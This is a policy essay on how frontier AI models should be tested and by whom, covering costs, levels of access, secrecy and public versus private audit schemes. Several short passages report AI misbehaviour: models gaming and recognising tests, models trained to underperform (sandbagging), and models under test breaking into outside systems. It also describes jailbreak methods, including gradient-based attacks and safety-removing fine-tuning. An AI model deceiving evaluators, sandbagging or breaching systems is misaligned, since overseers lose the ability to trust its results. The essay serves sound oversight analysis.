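AISI's budget gives a rough idea of what a serious test costs. The institute receives £66 million a year, or about £660,000 for each member of its technical staff, which covers support staff, computing and grants as well as wages. At that rate, the 60 person-weeks in the earlier example would cost just under £900,000 per model, and testing 30 models would take about 40% of the budget. The true cost may be lower, since some of the budget pays for research by outside groups.

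In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money has to last. Spread over four years, it would raise AISI's annual budget by almost half.

Computing costs vary much more than wages. If testers give a model 200 tasks, let it try each one ten times and pay $50 in computing for each attempt, they spend $100,000. If the model can usefully work ten times as long on each task, the same test may cost $1 million. So tests tend to become more expensive as models improve, even if the price of computing stays the same. Developers often cover part of this cost by letting evaluators use a model for free, as they do for METR, but then the developer can decide how much testing to support.

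Realistic hacking tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build the test responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it. One developer suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but would mean practising on other people's systems.

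These costs are a reason for a single body to build the test and share it, since three competing auditors might each have to buy their own set of flaws. AISI already shares Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that wider use of it would lower costs for new testing firms. But some duplication is worth paying for, because if every tester uses the same tasks, a mistake in the tasks affects every result, and developers have only one test to prepare for.

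Industry can pay for government testing as well as private auditing, through a levy that developers pay to the government or a central fund by a fixed formula. Banks and other financial firms already fund their British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. If six frontier developers split AISI's whole budget of roughly $80 million, each would pay about $13 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the levy would add at most 0.4% to that spending. If taxpayers paid instead, AISI would cost each person in Britain about £1 a year. Cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer either private or public testers, especially since taxpayers would probably still have to fund the government's checks on private auditors.

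Developers can also contribute in kind. Britain is setting up a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury, it gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This need not be a problem for a laboratory that doesn't test models, but a tester that relied on such credits for most of its computing would be poorly placed to criticise the companies that provide them.

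### Testers falling behind

In July 2026 Axios reported that evaluators were struggling to keep up with new models. Some said that developers now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers often share a single connection to the model with other groups, and the developer limits how much they can use it. The article relies on a small number of testers, some unnamed, so it can't show how common these problems are. If they are at all typical, they are serious, because by AISI's estimates a tester with only a few days can do little more than the light, automated tests.

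A larger staff would not help much when the developer limits access to the model. If a test needs 2,000 attempts and the developer allows 200 a day, the test takes ten days whether the tester employs five people or 500. More money could buy better benchmarks and more computing power, but testers can get more time with the model only if the developer grants it or the law requires it.

Benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because many frontier models now score too highly on routine hacking tests for the results to show which model is more dangerous. Amin Karbasi, a vice president at the technology company Cisco, called this a "crisis in benchmarking" and suspected that some developers train their models on the test questions. Cisco built its own benchmark because it could not find a good enough one. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, added that models increasingly cheat and recognise when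 someone is testing them. A good score may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

Chan attributed the short testing periods, the limited access and the cost of benchmarks to one cause, which is that developers share their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This affects both private and public testers. After the White House asked in September 2026 for American agencies to test new models first, AISI went without its usual access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is longer than a light or standard test takes, so AISI could have missed an entire release. AISI's expertise and money did not change, but on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that it was evaluating the latest models again, after the British government had worked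 with developers and the United States.

The following month, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for action in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report credits AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and lists the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British AI policy. Private auditors would have such a right under the FRONTIER Act, and government testers would have one under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The law can therefore give testers this advantage whether they are public or private.

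Some evaluators think outsiders should start testing a model while the developer is still training it, rather than shortly before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing for safety broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests.

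Testing earlier would mean more tests per model, but it might need fewer people than expected. With six evaluators per developer, as in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, covering six developers all year would take 36 people, about a third of AISI's technical staff. The evaluators would no longer have to fit their work into the last few days before a launch, but they would need much deeper access and might grow too familiar with the developer. According to Chan, earlier testing still would not solve the underlying problem that it is hard to contain a model much smarter than the people who built the container.

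## Secrecy and access to models

A tester who works inside a developer's organization during training will see information that the developer has good reasons to hide from competitors and thieves. Without any of that information, a tester can easily miss a dangerous ability. Choosing a tester therefore partly means deciding who can keep which secrets, and what the public loses when that information is kept from it.

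### Levels of access

For each input, a language model uses its weights to calculate numbers called activations, and then a probability for each possible next word. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of this information a tester can reach.

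| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any input | Run standard tests and try attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
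| White-box | The weights, activations and gradients | Calculate attacks, fine-tune the model and study how it reaches its answers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace problems to their causes and find gaps in the developer's tests |

If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, a black-box tester sees only the refusal. A grey-box tester might see that a new wording has cut the probability of refusal from 99.9% to 98%, and keep changing the request in the same direction. A developer can combine outside-the-box access with any of the other kinds.

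### What black-box tests miss

A black-box tester who gets a harmful answer has proved that the model will give one, but no number of harmless answers can prove that it won't. If a tester sends 10,000 randomly chosen user requests and gets no harmful answers, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a model that receives 100 million requests a day, that could mean as many as 30,000 harmful answers. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

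White-box testers can search for attacks more efficiently because they can use gradients to see which changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open-source model whose weights anyone can study, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. Black-box testers can therefore sometimes use the better attacks that deeper access produces.

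Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has hidden but not removed. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, training a model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety measures. A tester who can fine-tune a model learns what a thief could do with its stolen weights. ARC could not find this out about GPT-4.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. For example, a tester may want to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but a few hundred similar answers prove little. A white-box tester can check whether the model's activations distinguish the two groups. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating the groups differently. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, and a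 tester might fail to find the information because the tools were too weak.

The paper's strongest point is that a tester with more access can still do everything a black-box tester can, so deeper access can only add evidence. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits if developers open their models to testers, but the technical argument does not depend on trusting them. A better objection is that white-box tests can exaggerate the present danger of a closed model, because ordinary users can't reach its weights. The results matter more if the weights might be stolen, or if the developer plans to release them or sell a fine-tuning service.

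*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum for an informative audit. These tests show how the system will behave in practice, work on any kind of model and carry fewer security risks. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box tests are not enough, since the paper defends them only as a minimum.

Later work puts more emphasis on access to the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Such access can reveal dangerous uses of a model inside the company that no test of the released version would show.

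### Trade secrets, weights and attacks

Developers' trade secrets include training methods, computing budgets and plans for future models. A licensed firm under contract is probably the best private holder for them. Financial auditors already see comparable secrets under confidentiality clauses. They are trained to handle them and face penalties for using them for personal gain. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. However, an auditor with three clients knows the secrets of all three, and a leak cannot be reversed even if the contract penalizes it. Confidentiality reassures the developer, but it also prevents the auditor from showing the public its evidence.

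Most outside researchers would give up more for the same access. A journalist or academic who signs a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to publish their findings. Officials can keep trade secrets too, but a government also buys AI and may want one country's developers to win, so a developer has some reason to worry about how the government will use the information.

Very few testers need a copy of a model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, but each additional copy gives thieves another target. Small testers are more exposed to attack than the department is. According to METR (2026), attackers probed its systems in May and tried, without success,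 to reach internal data through a connection it had left open by mistake.

Test results can also be dangerous, for instance if they include a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Private firms, researchers and officials can all handle such results by telling the developer first and publishing later. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the company about 90 days to fix them, which delays the warning to everyone else. This practice works less well for AI, because an attack on one model may also work on competitors' models, so the tester may have to warn several developers.

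### Structured access and secure rooms

Testers can study a model closely without having a copy of its weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose giving researchers the minimum access that their work requires, through a controlled system. A study of political bias might need only answers from a version of the model that doesn't change during the study, whereas a search for hidden abilities would also need fine-tuning. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* had suggested special logins that let researchers see more than paying customers can.

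Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers get full access to a mock model and mock data. Testers write and debug their tests on the mock model, then submit the tests to run on the real one. This protects the weights and gives testers a lot of freedom. But the mock model won't have the real one's unexpected weaknesses, so testers who find something surprising will need several more rounds of writing and submitting tests.

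Structured access still requires trust. A tester could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of harmless-looking internal data, so the developer must be able to refuse certain requests. It might also refuse requests that could lead to embarrassing findings. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over refusals. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independent mediator for researchers' access, which would help if the mediator could overrule the developer.

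A developer that runs the system being tested can see every test and could train its next model to pass them. The tester also has to trust that the model they are connected to is the one the developer really uses. Brundage and colleagues say that the most demanding audits they propose could rule out serious deception of this kind, but that nobody can yet carry them out.

Testers can instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. There they can use the weights directly, read documents and question engineers, while the developer makes sure that no weights or documents leave the building. Inspectors work on site in other dangerous industries. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

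Testing in secure rooms at a developer's offices protects model weights from theft fairly well, but does less to stop the developer from influencing the result. Testers who spend months there may grow too close to the developer. The developer can also watch the tests unless the testers bring their own computers, which creates a new security problem. The arrangement is expensive, and it suits a few full-time evaluators much better than a large community of academics.

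### The argument from classified knowledge

A stronger argument for state testing is that tests for the most serious dangers require classified knowledge, meaning information about weapons or intelligence that only people with a government security clearance may legally hold. On this argument, the state must run those tests.

The premise about the tests is most convincing for nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's design would work, a tester has to know what a working design looks like. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret even if a private person produces it. A university team that got a working design out of a model might therefore hold a state secret without meaning to.

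The premise that testers need state secrets is weaker for biological weapons, because scientists publish much of the relevant research. The few government specialists who can check a recipe for a pathogen may be hard to replace mainly because their experience is rare. Testers can also measure how much a model helps people with a harmless laboratory task that takes similar skills. The premise is mostly false for loss of control, since METR and Apollo Research already study that risk without state secrets.

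Even testing a language model for nuclear risks requires classified knowledge for only some of the work. Outsiders can measure how often the model answers, and cleared specialists are needed only to write the most sensitive questions and judge the answers. This supports giving the state those two jobs, but not the whole test.

People outside government can hold clearances, so the premise about clearances, though broadly true, doesn't show that government employees must do the testing. Private contractors run the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and the Alan Turing Institute has advertised a research post that requires high-level clearance. A government could clear some of a licensed auditor's staff in the same way and still decide who saw the secrets.

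Giving contractors security clearances can take months, and the United States normally restricts clearances to citizens, which excludes many of its AI researchers. Contractors have leaked secrets, as have government employees and soldiers. Edward Snowden was working for a contractor when he copied the NSA's files in 2013. Cleared contractors would add expertise and staff, but their independence from the state would be limited, mainly because they would need the government's continued approval to do their job. An auditor that criticised a government test could fear losing its clearance, and courts rarely question decisions to revoke one.

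A developer may not want to send its weights to a government laboratory, and a government may not want to type classified questions into a developer's computers, where engineers could read them. One of them has to give way, or they need a secure site that both accept. Test results can also be hard to share. If officials find that a model reveals something classified, they can't fully explain the problem to engineers without clearances, who may be the only people able to fix it, so a developer would need some cleared staff of its own.

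### What secret tests can hide

Nobody outside an agency can tell whether a secret test is good, and the unpublished American testing framework already has this problem. A government might also keep its mistakes secret. AISI disclosed that a model it was testing had attacked a real software project, so government testers can be open about failures, but an agency with a fully classified programme would find it easier to stay silent.

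The state may also use what it learns from testing. According to press reports, the NSA knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and used it for spying before it warned the company. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and attackers then used the flaw to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. If a model found an unknown flaw during a test of its hacking abilities, the agency running the test could likewise be tempted to keep the flaw for its own operations rather than report it to the software's maker.

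This is a good reason to separate testing from spying where possible, or at least to require testers to report such flaws. It is not a strong argument against all state testing, because a private tester could sell the flaw. Secret government tests need someone else to check them. Legislators on intelligence committees can review them in private, but few have the technical skill. A second team with security clearance would be more likely to notice a weak test if it repeated some of them.

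Security planning can also overlook the state. A taskforce at RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, studied the risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. It considered evaluation companies and independent researchers but left out government regulators, who may hold as much material worth stealing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Private testers create the same difficulty when a developer controls what they can publish. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such acceleration matters for safety because a company whose models help build better ones may move faster than outsiders or its own safety staff can follow.

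According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 employees. As in its other risk assessments, METR took no payment but used the company's models for free.

METR saw data on Anthropic's training runs, the computing power they used, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this was mainly outside-the-box access. That suited the question, because a model's weights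 would reveal little about how fast a company is progressing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

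Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the report's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

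Details of how a leading company trains its models would help its competitors, and faster competitors could make the AI race more dangerous. That is a plausible reason for Anthropic to withhold them. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell how many of the omissions safety alone would have justified.

Readers can check some parts of the assessment better than others:

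| Conclusion | Evidence a reader can see | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has sped up | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, from an index that combines many benchmarks | Scores of models that Anthropic has not released |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | METR's estimate of about 80%, which it calls very uncertain | Much of the reasoning from internal data |
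| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | METR's statement that it found none | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed |

Even the best-supported conclusion is uncertain. The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Readers can conclude that Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, perhaps a lot, but they can't independently confirm what caused the acceleration or whether it will continue. The cuts are more serious because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

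METR's record of criticising Anthropic makes its judgement easier to trust. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR criticised the company again in November. In its public report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

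METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to two. This is a good reason to give testers private documents, even if they can't publish everything they read.

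Trust in one organisation is still a weak basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a developer could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would know. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, added that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. But some of the same details can help a competitor build more capable models, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts.

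Showing the full report to a few more people would be easier than publishing it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business and science committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy in November. Pip White, the company's head for Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but does not rule out showing it to a committee in private.

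Byrne's argument is persuasive, since a parliamentary committee doesn't train models. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would protect the document, and the committee's members would need technical help to judge the evidence. AISI's staff could provide that help, because they already handle developers' secrets. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier's report would go to a federal official automatically, so at least one person outside the company and the verifier could compare the evidence with the conclusions.

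## Ways of dividing the work between public and private testers

In 2023 the dispute was mostly about whether private auditors or government evaluators should test frontier models. Many later proposals divide the work between them. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, private verifiers would assess developers, while public officials would license the verifiers and decide whether to halt a model. How the work is divided now matters in practice because California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

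### How nine other audit systems divide it

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the European Union.

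The paper divides every audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and leaves out what happens afterwards. It rates each industry low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven factors:

| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the technical standards, and the share still in development |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Severity and likelihood of a relevant accident in a national risk register |
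| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the tests are |
| Sensitivity of the information | The strictest secrecy rules that apply to it |
| Market concentration | An index of how far a few firms dominate |
| Rarity of the skills | Typical salaries |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |

The paper uses "criticality" to mean the combination of uncertainty, possible harm, the cost of checking and sensitivity. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. The table shows five of the nine cases, with the average score across all the factors.

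| Case | Average score | Who does the auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Public bodies judge, and collect evidence together with the plants' own staff |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | Public bodies take a large part in every step |
| Medical software | 2.29 | The FDA assesses products directly |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Private firms do most of it |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors do it, and public bodies check the auditors |

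Sensitive information does not by itself explain why governments do their own testing. Private auditors examine radio devices, which score high for sensitive information, while the government examines medical software, which scores low. These exceptions slightly weaken the argument from classified knowledge. With only nine cases and rough measures, the comparison can show a pattern but not prove its cause.

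Stein and colleagues say that their cases describe existing audit systems and do not measure how well they work. They assume that an audit system works well when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's conditions. This caveat matters for aviation, one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, because the FAA had left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

To score the concentration of the AI market, the paper uses the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It assumes two firms with 25% each and four with 12.5% each:

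2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875.

Nuclear power generation scores 1,500, air transport 1,030 and accounting 138. The AI shares are assumptions, but the result does not depend much on them. Six equal firms would score 1,667, and it would take about ten to bring the index down to the level of air transport.

The paper's scores for the other factors are much less certain. Its average score for advanced AI ranges from 1.7, lower than for power grids, to 2.86, higher than for nuclear plants. This range is too wide to show whether governments should treat frontier models like aircraft or more like credit ratings. The answer depends on how dangerous policymakers think the models are.

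### The three-step logic

From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive a procedure that a government can apply to each type of audit:

1. **Decide how critical the audit is.** If the possible harm is severe and uncertain, or the audit needs sensitive information and costly checks, a public body or experts it appoints should do the work. Developers should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard.
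2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** Some organisations already have the staff, skills and access, or can build them quickly. A large number of audits favours private firms, as long as they don't need sensitive information.
3. **Choose the suitable auditor.** This is the one whose independence and resources match the answers to the first two steps.

For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. A test team might include officials, outside experts appointed by the government, and senior staff from the developer. Private firms would audit how the developer manages risk, do most security audits, and run standard benchmarks. The government would accredit these firms, set quality standards, and penalise failures.

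This division could change over time. In aviation, medicine and several other fields, public bodies learned from their access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. Governments could do the same with frontier models, testing heavily at first and handing work to private auditors as the methods become established. The opposite order would be harder, because an agency that had never tested a model would struggle to take over when private auditors failed.

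### How many officials this would take

Stein and colleagues also estimate how many people a government would need. They divide the number of government staff who do comparable work in an industry by the industry's revenue, and then scale the result to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. For aviation, this gives

1,822 staff ÷ $63 billion × $25 billion ≈ 720,

which the paper presents as a range of 600 to 900. Medical devices, with 1,207 staff and revenue of about $185 billion, give roughly 160, or a range of 100 to 200. The paper concludes that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks stay high and a few firms still dominate. AISI, with about 200 staff in total, is already near the top of the range for medical devices.

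The paper acknowledges that revenue is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. If AI revenue grew tenfold, the aviation ratio would imply about 7,000 officials, even if the same six companies released the same number of models.

The comparison also makes supervising private auditors look almost free. For company accounts, it counts two SEC officials who handle the accounting oversight board's appointments and budget, but leaves out the board's own staff, who supervise the auditors. A government that chose private AI auditors because of this figure would probably find that supervising them cost more than it expected.

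### Private auditors with a public supervisor

Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private auditors, both companies and non-profits, even for work that needs access to a model's internals. They argue that users, investors and insurers need trustworthy conclusions about information that developers have good reasons to keep confidential. Developers can't credibly provide those conclusions by "grading their own homework", and governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the auditing themselves.

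A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, would supervise the private firms. The supervisor could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have the final say over the supervisor's standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on developers.

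The proposal grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, it recommends the second level, at which auditors get more access and examine the company more broadly. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

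Where a government only oversees private auditors, the supervisor is the weak point. Stein and colleagues found that its staff can be generalists who assess the auditors and their procedures. At the FDA, which examines products itself, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the audit teams. Generalists might not notice that an auditor's test is too easy, so the supervisor would need experienced testers of its own.

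However, Brundage and colleagues raise a good objection to dividing the work when they warn against judging a whole company from one of its parts. Suppose a government team finds a released model safe, and a private auditor finds the company's paperwork in order. Both could be right and still miss that employees are using a more capable model internally with little monitoring. An auditor responsible for the whole company would be more likely to find this. If several testers share the work, somebody has to receive all their reports and look for gaps between them.

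Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions, which could gain work from a larger audit industry, helped write the paper. But the two sides overlap. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote both papers, although not everyone who worked on the 2026 paper endorses everything in it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes much more public control, through a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, and could pause development. This would put one network in charge of all three kinds of audit, but the governments of countries with leading developers would have to accept its orders.

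### Dividing the work test by test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) divides the work more finely, but considers only who should design each test. A government institute could do it alone, work with contractors, fund outside groups, or leave it to AI companies. The paper recommends first ruling out any option that lacks the necessary skills, money, clearances or access to models, then favoring whoever can produce a good test quickly and is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk.

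A conflict of interest matters less when others can verify the test. A public body might reasonably let a company design a test if it could quickly find out that the test did not work. Urgency can also outweigh other concerns, and when a danger is close and no good test exists, the paper favors giving the job to whoever is fastest.

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on behalf of outside testers, who would then depend less on the goodwill and contracts of the companies they examine. They recommend that several independently funded groups be able to design tests, so that testing can continue if a government cuts one institute's budget.

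In its 2024 policy statement *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, the AI developer Anthropic also expected private companies, universities and governments to share the work. The law would require a small set of tests, and government agencies might run some of them, mainly those for threats to national security. Private firms could run other compulsory tests, much as accountants audit companies' books.

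Anthropic proposed testing in two stages, much like AISI's levels of testing. Developers would first run fast, automated tests that err towards false alarms, and any sign of trouble would lead to a more thorough test. Developers would therefore control the tests that determine whether anyone looks further. They have to spend time and money on a false alarm but may face no consequences from a missed danger for years, so somebody else should choose the first-stage tests and repeat some of them.

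Anthropic wanted few compulsory tests because rules are hard to remove and because heavy rules favour large companies that can afford to comply. These are fair concerns, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in facing fewer tests.

### California

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, leaves most of the work to the developer. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law. Under this approach, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have much of the expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

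The approach goes back to a June 2025 report by a state working group. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group called third-party risk assessments "essential". Senate Bill 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The resulting law still relies on trust in developers, without the bill's main provision for outside verification.

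Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluations and assessments. This seems right, since officials can't check a claim about a model's abilities from the company's documents alone and need their own testers or outside ones. According to another California Assembly analysis, a separate state bill would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors, with seats for the attorney general and the head of the accountancy board. That would bring California closer to private auditing under public supervision.

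### The European Union

The European Union combines outside evaluators with a public authority that can test models itself. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. These companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies to only a small number of companies.

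Developers that sign this chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Both exceptions are understandable, since minor updates don't need a full new assessment and good evaluators are scarce. But a developer could interpret either one too broadly to avoid scrutiny, unless the Commission examined its reasons.

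The evaluators' access is much better than ARC's was in 2022 and can include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. However, the developer still finds the evaluators, and the code does not require them to hold a state licence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the European Commission's AI Office held on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

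The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Euronews said in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

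These powers could correct some of the weaknesses of developer-chosen evaluators. If the Commission repeated a sample of their tests, the repeats would work much like the backchecks in Gujarat. But the power to test only deters leniency if the Commission uses it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions are useful, but they can't show whether an evaluator's test was too easy. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts to advise the AI Office on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models.

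### Three jobs under the different schemes

Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model. Someone runs a standard benchmark of its knowledge of biology, someone tests whether it could help make a biological weapon, and someone checks whether the developer has followed its own safety policy. The schemes would divide these jobs roughly as follows:

| Scheme | Standard benchmark | Biological-weapons test | Audit of the safety policy |
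|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Private testers under public supervision | A public body, with experts it appoints | Private auditors under public supervision |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | Private auditors with deep access | Private auditors |
| Anthropic's 2024 statement | The developer, as a quick first check | Government, at least for classified questions | Possibly private firms |
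| California's law | The developer | The developer, with government checking its claims | The developer, with government checking its claims |
| European Union | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer and outside evaluators, with the Commission able to test too | The developer's own assurance staff, with the Commission able to enforce the rules |

**The benchmark** causes the least disagreement, because none of the schemes requires a government to run it. It needs only black-box access, and Stein and colleagues estimate that an automated run takes one to three people a week. For 30 significant models a year, that is 30 to 90 person-weeks, or a year's work for at most about two people. Private testers can easily do this, but a public body could too, so the better argument for private testers is that competition may produce better benchmarks.

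The choice of benchmark matters more than who runs it. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, while one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer exam questions about viruses without being any help to an amateur in a laboratory. But a low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability, and Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train models to underperform on tests of particular abilities. A public body should therefore repeat the benchmark on some models, ideally with questions the developer has not seen.

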